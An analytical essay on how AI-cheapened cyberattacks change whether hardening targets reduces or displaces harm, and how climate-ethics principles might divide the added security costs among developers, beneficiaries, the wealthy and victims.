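A simple model can show when protecting targets reduces harm and when it moves the harm elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten businesses each hold £1,000 that a criminal could steal. An attempt costs the criminal £150 and succeeds 20% of the time against an unprotected business, but 2% of the time against a protected one. It therefore brings in £200 on average from an unprotected business, which makes it worth the cost, but only £20 from a protected one. The local criminals have time for ten attempts a month.

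Suppose criminals make ten attempts across ten businesses, and each attempt on an unhardened business has a 20% chance of success. If no business is hardened, the criminals can expect 10 × 0.20 = 2 successes. If five businesses visibly harden themselves, the criminals make all ten attempts on the other five and still expect two successes, so the money spent on hardening has moved crime to other businesses without reducing it.

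If the criminals can't tell which five are hardened, an average attempt brings in

0.5 × £200 + 0.5 × £20 = £110

which is less than it costs, so the attacks stop. Hardening just three businesses would have been enough, because the average would then be £146.

Now suppose that AI cuts the cost of an attempt to £10 and lets criminals attack as many businesses as they like. An attack on even a hardened business is worth £20 on average, so hiding the protection no longer deters anyone. If the criminals try each business once, they can expect 5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 1.1 successes.

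| Expected successes | £150 per attempt, ten attempts in all | £10 per attempt, one on each business |
|---|---|---|
| No business hardened | 2 | 2 |
| Five visibly hardened | 2 | 1.1 |
| Five secretly hardened | 0 | 1.1 |

Protecting one target shifts attacks to others only if attackers have limited capacity. A criminal with time for only ten attempts has to choose, so protecting one business sends him to another. Software that can attack every business poses the same risk to unprotected ones whether or not their neighbours are hardened. But unprotected businesses also lose the free protection they used to get from neighbours with hidden defences, so hardening mainly benefits the businesses that have it.

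Making attempts cheap removes the deterrence, but the displacement stops only when criminals can also make unlimited attempts. If an attempt cost £10 but the criminals could still make only ten, they would aim all ten at the visibly unprotected businesses and again expect two successes.

The £150 case overstates displacement in one respect, because it assumes that a robbed business soon has another £1,000. If the money isn't replaced, a second criminal who doesn't know whether the first succeeded can expect only £160 from an open business, and a third only £128, which is less than the attempt costs. With seven of the ten businesses visibly hardened, only six attempts would be worth making, two on each open business, and the expected successes would fall to about 1.1. *Small World*, a paper on attackers who pursue the same victims, finds that several attackers together always extract less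 than one would alone. Visible protection can therefore reduce crime once too many criminals are pursuing the remaining targets, as the researchers who studied London's steering locks expected.

### Repeated attempts and layers of defence

Trying each business once makes sense if a second attempt would only repeat the first. Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that this has usually been true of large automated attacks, which typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI might make each attempt different. If so, a criminal with a 2% chance each time would need 50 tries on average, which would cost £7,500 at the old price but £500 at the new one. With £1,000 to gain, he would keep trying until he got in, and hardening would only delay him.

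Lohn's answer is to add layers. If a target has n defences, each of which fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Each extra defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a hardened business adds a defence that stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The chance of success falls from 2% to 0.2%, so a criminal needs 500 attempts on average, at a cost of £5,000, and has no reason to start. This restores the deterrence that a fifteenfold fall in cost had removed.

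This works only if the layers fail independently, and a stolen administrator's password may get an attacker past several at once. Attackers may also learn, and if a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, two defences that each fail 2% of the time hold for only about 98 attempts, not 2,500. In that case, someone has to notice the attempts and repair the damage. In one of Lohn's examples, 15 defences each take about 20 attempts to break, the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, and the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets in is below 5%. A bank could run a system like that, but a dental practice would need its email provider or hosting company to do it.

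### Why so many careless users escaped

Weak targets have long benefited from attackers' inability to identify them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users came to no harm, although about a fifth used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. It argues that an attacker who targets millions of strangers has to make a profit on average, and most of those strangers are not worth the effort.

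"Where Do All the Attacks Go?" gives the example of a bank customer who uses her dog's name as her password. Suppose that 1% of people do this, and that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If that account holds $100, the attack is profitable only if it costs less than a hundredth of a cent per person. If 100 attackers try it, they all reach the same account and share the $100. The customer is safe because too few people choose passwords this way for the attack to be profitable.

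AI weakens this protection but doesn't always remove it. Suppose an AI agent could find the dog's name for 10% of people and the username for 10%. One person in 10,000 would then be vulnerable. If accounts held $100, each search would earn one cent on average, which is probably still less than it costs. If they held $10,000, each search would earn $1. Attackers might then find it worthwhile to target careless people with savings, but not those with little money. This protection has only ever worked against attackers who want money and don't know their victims, so it doesn't stop someone like a vengeful classmate.

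Attackers who can't afford to try everyone need a sign of which targets are profitable. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates how reliable this sign must be. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If attempts became 15 times cheaper, as in the model, the attacker would need only one success in 300 attempts, and the sign would have to be only about 33 times as common. The article suggests that banks could create fake accounts to waste attackers' effort. A bank would pay for this hidden protection on behalf of all its customers.

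Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that hacking was limited by a shortage of skilled people, not of weak targets. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used a second login check. Most firms without these protections escaped serious attacks, and Murphy and Stone conclude that attackers had not yet targeted them. Florêncio and Herley's model shows that low profits would explain the same pattern.

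### When collecting the money is the hard part

A thief who gets into a bank account still needs a money mule to move the money out of the bank's reach. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, each mule is useful only once or twice, and the number of mules thieves can recruit limits this kind of theft more than the number of passwords they can steal.

Suppose AI agents attack 500 unprotected dental practices and break into 100, but the gang using them has only enough money mules to rob five. If half the practices harden their systems, break-ins fall to 55, but the gang still robs five practices. If it chooses at random among the practices it has broken into, the hardened half's share of the thefts falls from one in two to one in eleven. Hardening reduces total harm because 45 practices no longer have to clean up after a break-in, but it only moves the thefts to unprotected practices.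 A bank that closes mule accounts would reduce thefts for everyone.

AI may loosen this limit too. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack for about $0.70. Average ransoms had passed $2 million by then, and gangs preferred prominent victims, but *Ransomware 3.0* argues that automation makes smaller victims profitable. The laboratory work did not include negotiating with victims or collecting payments, the sort of dull work that Hughes and colleagues consider an obstacle to growth. Until AI can do this work, gangs will still have to choose their victims, and some losses will move from protected victims to unprotected ones.

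### Displacement measured online

The best direct evidence of displacement online concerns denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) covers such attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Some of these countries had begun to enforce the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that commits its members to help each other's investigations. Enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, but not in countries that had opted out of parts of this cooperation.

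According to a summary from HKUST (2017), a Hong Kong university, attacks increased in countries that did not enforce the treaty, which the researchers attribute to displacement. This fits a model in which attackers have limited capacity and choose among targets. But neither account gives the share of prevented attacks that moved elsewhere, and the study measured the effect of law enforcement, not of hardening targets. The threat of arrest may also deter AI-assisted attackers less. Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide the habits and reused tools that help investigators recognise a particular group.

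Police have also tried to cut off the supply of attacks. Some websites rent out denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month, and in December 2022 police seized the sites of 48 of the largest services. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of them returned, half of those within 19 hours. The new sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Even so, attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. A quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, so some customers evidently knew where else to go. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, all of which returned, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

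These customers moved between suppliers, much as the users of a banned nudify site or a closed AI account might. In an earlier campaign aimed at customers rather than suppliers, British police spent a few thousand pounds over six months from December 2017 on search adverts warning that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Many users of these services are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of a game or disrupt a school exam, so those deterred by the adverts probably had little reason to attack a stranger abroad.

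### What is missing for AI-assisted attacks

Amazon investigated an attacker with little skill who used AI tools to break into networks through FortiGate firewalls. When the attacker met strong defences, "they simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting", according to Amazon's findings quoted in TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*.

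Protection displaces an attack only if the attacker would otherwise have left the second victim alone. The attacker here showed little interest in particular countries or industries and might have attacked the softer targets anyway, so this may not be displacement.

Reports on AI-assisted hacking count break-ins and occasionally the money spent on them. They don't show whether attempts on unprotected sites increase when other sites become harder to attack. In the model with ten attempts, visibly hardening half the businesses doubles the number of attempts on the rest. If attackers have unlimited capacity, that number doesn't change. A large hosting company could look for this effect because it can see failed attempts as well as successful ones.

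It would also help to know what share of AI-assisted break-ins end in a theft or a ransom, which would show whether the difficulty of collecting the money still limits attackers. Another useful figure is how much an agent's chance of success changes after many failures against the same target. If it falls quickly, ordinary hardening will hold against cheap attempts, but if it stays the same, small organisations will need more layers of defence than most of them can run themselves.

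## Arguments about a fair division of the cost

If a small organisation needs more layers of defence than it can run itself, its hosting company or software supplier may have to run them. That makes that company the cheapest defender, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

Suppose a small clinic used to spend $2,000 a year on security (the figures here are invented). Hacking has since become so cheap that the clinic would need to spend $10,000 a year on conventional protection to be as safe as before. Security tools that use AI provide the same safety for $6,000. The clinic must now pay an extra $4,000 a year because of a change it did nothing to cause.

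Bernardi and colleagues compare adapting to AI with adapting to a warmer climate. They want governments, philanthropists and companies all to fund adaptation, but they don't say how to divide the cost. Philosophers have long argued about who should pay for sea walls and other protection against climate change. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, climate ethicists have largely converged on three principles: the polluter pays, the beneficiary pays, and those most able to pay do so. Persson, Eriksson and Knaggård (2021) discuss a fourth, which they call self-help, in *A Fair Distribution of Responsibility for Climate Adaptation*.

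| Principle | Who would pay the clinic's extra $4,000 |
|---|---|
| Those who add to the risk pay | The hacker, then the developers whose models made hacking cheaper |
| Those who profit from AI pay | Developers, investors, chip makers and businesses that use AI |
| Those most able to pay do so | Wealthy companies and people, mostly through taxes |
| Each pays for its own protection | The clinic |

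### Those who add to the risk

Applied to the clinic, the polluter pays principle has three premises:

1. People who put others at risk should bear the cost of dealing with that risk.
2. AI developers have put the clinic at risk by making hacking cheaper.
3. The extra $4,000 is a cost of dealing with that risk.

If all three are true, the developers owe the clinic $4,000 a year between them.

The comparison with climate change fails at the second premise, because carbon dioxide warms the planet without anyone else acting, whereas a model harms the clinic only if a criminal decides to use it for that purpose. The criminal should plainly be the first to pay.

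Persson and colleagues offer a partial reply. They found that emissions were a poor guide to who should pay for a town's flood defences, because hardly any resident emits enough to make a noticeable difference. They suggest asking instead who has raised or lowered the risk of harm. A householder who paves over a garden makes the neighbours' homes more likely to flood, and so owes more than one who kept the lawn. Similarly, a developer that sells hacking ability without checking its customers has raised other people's risk.

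A hacker, unlike rain, makes decisions, so anyone who wants the developer to pay must still explain why the hacker's crime doesn't cancel the developer's obligation. The best answer is that several people can be responsible for the same harm. A pharmacist who leaves the drugs cabinet open overnight owes something to anyone the stolen drugs injure, though the thief owes more. When nobody can find the thief, the question is who should take over the thief's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* calls this "duty-reallocation" and describes proposals for some people to do more than their fair share because others do nothing. A developer that took over a hacker's share would be paying partly for someone else's wrong, so the claim against it is weaker than the claim against a polluter. It is still stronger than any claim against the clinic, which added nothing to the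 risk.

Climate change is also easier to measure, because emissions have a common unit. Bernardi and colleagues consider AI's part in causing harm far more indirect and unpredictable than that of greenhouse gases or cigarettes. *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) responds to a similar objection about the climate by arguing that practical difficulties call for caution in applying a principle but don't make it wrong. That is fair, but someone still has to estimate how much the clinic is owed.

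How much a developer owes might also depend on how easily it could have avoided adding to the risk. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, Knight criticises Caney for treating emissions that are hard to avoid like those that are easy to avoid. A developer can easily avoid letting one account attack hundreds of websites, but it can hardly build a model that is good at repairing software and bad at finding the flaws. On Knight's distinction, the developer would owe much more for allowing the attacks than for the model's ability to find flaws.

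Developers can reply that AI also makes defence cheaper. In the example, it has already saved the clinic $4,000 compared with conventional protection, so the clinic claims $4,000 rather than $8,000. If AI tools bring the clinic's bill below $2,000, it will have no claim. But one organisation's saving doesn't compensate another for its extra costs. If a large hospital saves $50,000 a year on security while the clinic pays $4,000 more, their combined costs fall but the clinic is still worse off.

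Even a developer that fully accepted the principle would not pay the whole cost. Caney lists three things a polluter pays rule can't cover: the emissions of people who have died, warming with natural causes, and emissions that poor people need to live decently. For AI, the closest equivalents of the first two are harm from bankrupt developers' models and hacking that never needed AI, which is what the clinic's original $2,000 was for.

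### Those who profit from AI

A rule based on profit avoids the argument about the hacker's choice. Its premise is that nobody should keep the gains from an activity and leave the costs to others. AI companies, their investors and their chip suppliers gain from AI, and the clinic's security bill is one of its costs. Under this rule, they should pay the bill in proportion to their gains, whichever model the hacker used.

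The principle is hard to apply because so many people benefit. Persson and colleagues ask whether an employee owes more for flood defences because the employer became a market leader through cheap, polluting technology before the employee arrived. They conclude that the principle makes ethical sense but that nobody could apply it within a town. The clinic may also be a beneficiary. If software that writes up appointments saves its doctors $5,000 worth of time a year, the clinic gains more from AI than it loses, and it might receive nothing under the principle. The company that sells the clinic its security tools also profits from hacking, as a locksmith profits from burglary, but few people would think a locksmith should pay for burglaries.

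Caney's later chapter *Distributive Justice and Climate Change* makes the more basic objection that gaining from something is not enough to show that someone owes anything. An Indian peasant without electricity may gain a little from someone else's excessive use of it, but charging her would be unfair because she still has less than she is entitled to. A clinic that treats uninsured patients for free is in a similar position, however much it saves by using AI to write up appointments.

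Gains may still justify a limited charge when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Caney imagines that treading on a certain spot harms people on the other side of the globe, and that nobody could have known. It would be unfair to charge the walker for all the harm, but if the walker gained from treading there, it is not unfair to ask for payment up to the amount of the gain. Suppose a small laboratory published a model before anyone could have foreseen its use in hacking, and earned $20,000 from it. On this view, the laboratory would owe at most $20,000, however much damage hackers did. Companies that signed the August 2026 warning about AI-driven attacks can't plead ignorance about the models they release now, so this cap would not apply to them.

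A common objection to charging developers is that they would raise their prices to cover the charge. Suppose developers with 100 million paying customers were charged $1 billion a year and passed on all of it. Each customer would pay $10 more a year. If the clinic were a customer, it would pay that $10 and get help with a $4,000 bill. Caney describes a similar arrangement for the climate, in which firms buy permits to emit and pass the cost on to consumers. Under this principle, passing on the cost is acceptable because customers profit from AI too. Poor customers are an exception, but a government could exempt them, as Caney suggests for carbon taxes.

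The objection is stronger when customers can switch to a free open-weight model. Developers then can't raise their prices much, so their investors bear the charge. Developers that pay it also lose customers to those that don't.

### Those most able to pay

The third principle assigns the cost to those most able to pay, regardless of who caused the problem. Its premises are that the clinic's patients need protection, that someone has to pay for it, and that the wealthy can pay while giving up less that matters to them. If the clinic has $40,000 a year left after its other expenses, spending $4,000 on the new security takes a tenth of that. The same amount would be negligible for a large technology company.

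Wealthy people may object to paying for something that isn't their fault. Caney replies that every option burdens someone who isn't at fault. Either the rich pay, the poor pay, or nobody pays and the victims suffer the harm. Of these groups, the rich have the least reason to complain.

Jagers and Duus-Otterström (2007), in *Intergenerational Responsibility*, raise two objections that are harder to answer. The first, which they call "double penalizing", is that a rich country that has already paid to clean up its own economy must also pay for countries that have not. The second is that a poor polluter has a "constant excuse" and can keep polluting because it will never have to pay. In the clinic's case, a rich developer that had spent heavily on safeguards would fund the new security, while a struggling start-up that had published a hacking model without safeguards would owe nothing.

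Caney avoids much of this by combining two principles. Contributors pay for what they caused, unless that would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy pay for the rest, and those whose wealth came about unjustly pay a larger share. Jagers and Duus-Otterström thought an earlier version of this view was the best of those they examined, but they worried that it left poor polluters with no reason to stop. That worry is smaller for AI, because the exemption is meant to protect people from poverty and so wouldn't cover a start-up.

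*Distributive Justice and Climate Change* questions applying ability to pay to only one problem. If the rich should pay for the clinic's security because they are rich, they should pay for malaria treatment and schools for the same reason, and what they owe for one depends on what they already give to the others. This is a good argument for funding the clinic's security from general taxation instead of a special AI fund. It also means that the $4,000 for security has to compete with spending on vaccines and nurses, which may be a better use of the money.

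Persson and colleagues count knowledge and control over property as kinds of ability, along with money. The supplier of the clinic's record-keeping software may be best able to secure it, although a ministry is best able to pay.

### Each for itself

The case for making the clinic pay is that it benefits from its own security, it knows its systems and what losses it could bear, and nobody has a duty to pay for someone else's benefit.

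Private insurance works in much this way. *Loss and Damage from Climate Change* explains that a private insurer's clients pay according to the risk they bring, which it calls mutuality. Under the alternative, solidarity, payments go to those in need and contributions don't fully follow risk. If AI raised the clinic's yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 1% to 4%, its premium under mutuality would rise from $1,000 to $4,000, before the insurer's own costs. Under solidarity, organisations that hackers rarely attack would pay part of the increase.

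Persson and colleagues find self-help ethically doubtful because it puts the whole responsibility on the victim, regardless of who caused the problem or whether the victim can cope. Under self-help, two clinics would face the same bill even if one performs cosmetic surgery on the rich and the other treats homeless people. Persson and colleagues also report that the climate ethicists who discuss self-help don't favour it.

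Its defenders can argue that it is at least feasible. Jagers and Duus-Otterström expected countries to end up with something like private insurance against climate change, because such insurance doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to pay for others. The clinic is in the same position, since it can't leave its records exposed while philosophers and legislators decide who should pay. This is a reason for the clinic to pay first, but it doesn't show that the clinic should bear the final cost, because a health ministry or the developers could repay it later.

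The argument for self-help is more convincing when people choose the risk. Persson and colleagues suggest that people who choose to live in flood-prone areas might pay more for insurance, with a discount for those who have adapted their homes. A clinic that ignores free updates for years has similarly chosen its risk, unlike one that installs every update and still needs another $4,000 of protection.

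### Handing prevention to citizens and firms

Governments have often favoured something like self-help. In *The Limits of the Sovereign State* (1996), the sociologist David Garland used "responsibilisation" for a change in how governments dealt with crime. They could not bring high crime rates down, so they told householders, shops, employers and manufacturers that the police could not prevent crime alone and that everyone had to help.

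Many governments publish cybersecurity advice and leave people who don't follow it to face the consequences. Karen Renaud and colleagues asked in 2018 whether this approach, known as responsibilisation, is reasonable. They accept that it works for some risks, but think that in cybersecurity it has helped attackers to succeed, and they want governments to do more than give advice.

It is hard to test whether responsibilisation helped the attackers, because cybercrime also grew as more people went online. The case against relying on advice is still strong. Attackers change their methods, so the clinic's receptionist has to keep learning new rules, whereas a householder can buy a smoke alarm once and forget about it for years. The person who ignores the advice is also often not the one who suffers, as with hijacked household cameras.

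But a government can't install updates on every private computer, and many people would object if it tried. Garland's term also covers more than advice to the public, because a government that makes carmakers fit immobilisers is handing crime prevention to private firms too. The objection therefore applies better to governments that choose the wrong private party. If the government required the clinic's software supplier to install updates remotely, the work would still fall to a private firm, but one able to do it.

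### Careless victims

When victims can take useful precautions, giving the careless ones less protection might encourage them to do so. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Alon Harel examined this idea for criminal law in *Blaming the Victim* (1995). The state could, for example, punish offenders less severely for robbing people who took no precautions. They found that this can encourage useful precautions if people would otherwise take too few.

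The same reasoning applies to compensation. Suppose that an attack would cost the clinic $40,000, and that a second login check, which costs $300 a year in staff time, cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 5% to 1%. The check prevents an expected loss of $1,600 a year, so it is well worth having. But if a public fund refunds 90% of losses, the clinic itself saves only $160 and has no reason to bother. Now suppose that the fund refunds only 75% to clinics without the check:

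| | Expected loss the clinic bears | Cost of the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check, 90% refund | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Without the check, 75% refund | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| With the check, 90% refund | $40 | $300 | $340 |

The lower refund makes the check worth buying, and the clinic still gets most of its money back if it forgets.

The result changes if the check mainly moves attacks elsewhere. If nine in ten of the prevented attacks hit other clinics instead, the check costs $300 but saves only $160 overall. The lower refund would then lead clinics to spend money diverting attacks to one another. A penalty for carelessness is useful only when the precaution is cheap, the victim knows about it and the precaution reduces total harm.

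Many people object that such rules blame the person who was wronged. A thief has no more right to an unlocked bicycle than to a locked one, so the owner's carelessness doesn't make the theft less wrong. This objection is strong against punishing the thief less but weaker against giving the owner a lower refund, because an insurer that refuses to pay for an unlocked bicycle isn't excusing the thief. The owner may still hear the refusal as blame, though, and victims who expect blame may not report the crime.

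The objection is strongest where the victim had no reasonable precaution to take. A girl was not careless to appear in a school photograph that a classmate later used to make a sexual deepfake of her. A receptionist was not careless merely because they were fooled by a cloned voice that sounded like the dentist. A refund rule that did not account for such cases would leave victims to bear losses they could not reasonably have prevented.

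### When richer people buy protection

If hardening moves harm elsewhere, the harm will tend to fall on people who can't afford hardening. In *Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave* (2010), the economists Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied something close to this in Argentina, where crime rose steeply in the late 1990s. The share of people who became victims rose almost 50% more among the poor than among the rich.

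They then compared robberies at home with robberies in the street. Home robberies increased significantly more for the poor than for the rich, who could protect themselves with alarms or private guards. Street robberies increased by similar amounts for both groups. Money buys less protection in the street, where rich people can do little except try not to look rich. If poor people had suffered more only because their neighbourhoods were becoming more dangerous, street robbery should have shown the same gap. The pattern therefore suggests that the gap in home robberies arose because richer households were better protected.

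The evidence doesn't show how many robberies moved from richer homes to poorer ones. The guards may have driven robbers to poorer homes, or they may have protected the rich from an increase that the poor would have suffered anyway. The poor need help in both cases, but only in the first case did richer households make them worse off.

If criminals respond to stronger security by choosing easier targets, the contribution principle counts a hospital that visibly hardens its network as adding to the risk of the clinic down the road. The hospital contributes in the same way that an AI developer does, with a criminal's choice standing between its action and the harm. Nobody would say that the hospital should have left its patients' records exposed. But Persson and colleagues hold that adaptation which harms others can't count towards what a person owes, even if it reduces that person's own risk.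 A government could let the hospital protect itself but give it no credit for security that merely moves attacks to the clinic. It could then spend public money on the clinic first.

Poor people can also suffer without any displacement. Blakeley (2026), in *Who Pays for Cyberwar?*, argues that large companies can pay for security and absorb their losses, while people on low incomes depend on organisations that can't. In November 2026 an attack, which the prime minister said AI had enabled, forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to disable online systems for pensions and benefits. A wealthy person might not have noticed, but someone living on benefits may have no savings to cover a late payment. Blakeley's essay is an opinion piece that doesn't measure who lost what, and she accepts that criminals are less likely to target small firms than large ones. Her point about dependence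 still holds, and it means that a government can protect many poor people by hardening a few public systems, without asking them to buy anything.

### Poorer countries

The differences between countries are larger still. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how well a country could cope with AI misuse by looking at how exposed it is, how well it could respond to an attack, and how it is preparing for the longer term. Their suggested indicators include national income per person, the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, tax revenue, the number of security professionals and how quickly organisations install updates.

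A trial of the method on Australia found gaps even there, including in medical stockpiles and in checks on purchases of dangerous biological and chemical materials. Gandhi and colleagues couldn't say whether Australia was well enough prepared overall, because they had no standard to compare it with. The trial covered only one rich country, so it doesn't measure the difference between rich and poor countries. But a government with few specialists and little tax revenue will struggle to fill gaps like these if Australia has not yet done so.

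If developers and governments decide whether a model is safe enough to release by asking only whether American hospitals and British banks could withstand its misuse, they may approve one that does serious damage in countries with weaker defences. Gandhi and colleagues want developers to consider such differences before release. Acting on them would be difficult with an open-weight model, since its developer can't keep it out of the countries least able to cope with misuse.

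The comparison with climate change fits poor countries better than it fit the single clinic. Most poor countries have contributed little to the development of advanced AI, have earned little from it and have little money to spare, so the first three principles assign most of the cost to others. Only the self-help principle would leave a clinic in a poor country to pay the whole $4,000, which might be a nurse's yearly salary.

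Caney would partly exempt China from paying for its emissions because many of its people were poor and its emissions per person were about a quarter of America's. Some developers of powerful open-weight models are in China, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a wealthy AI company there. Caney applies his principles to firms as well as states, so the company could owe money even if the country's poorer citizens did not.

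One objection is that poor countries may also gain the most from cheap AI, for example where doctors and programmers are scarce, and that concern for their safety could become an excuse to keep models from them. Countries with few online services also have less for hackers to attack. Both points count against withholding models, but not against paying for protection. A country just starting to put its banks and health records online could build in much of the protection from the start if someone helped with the cost.
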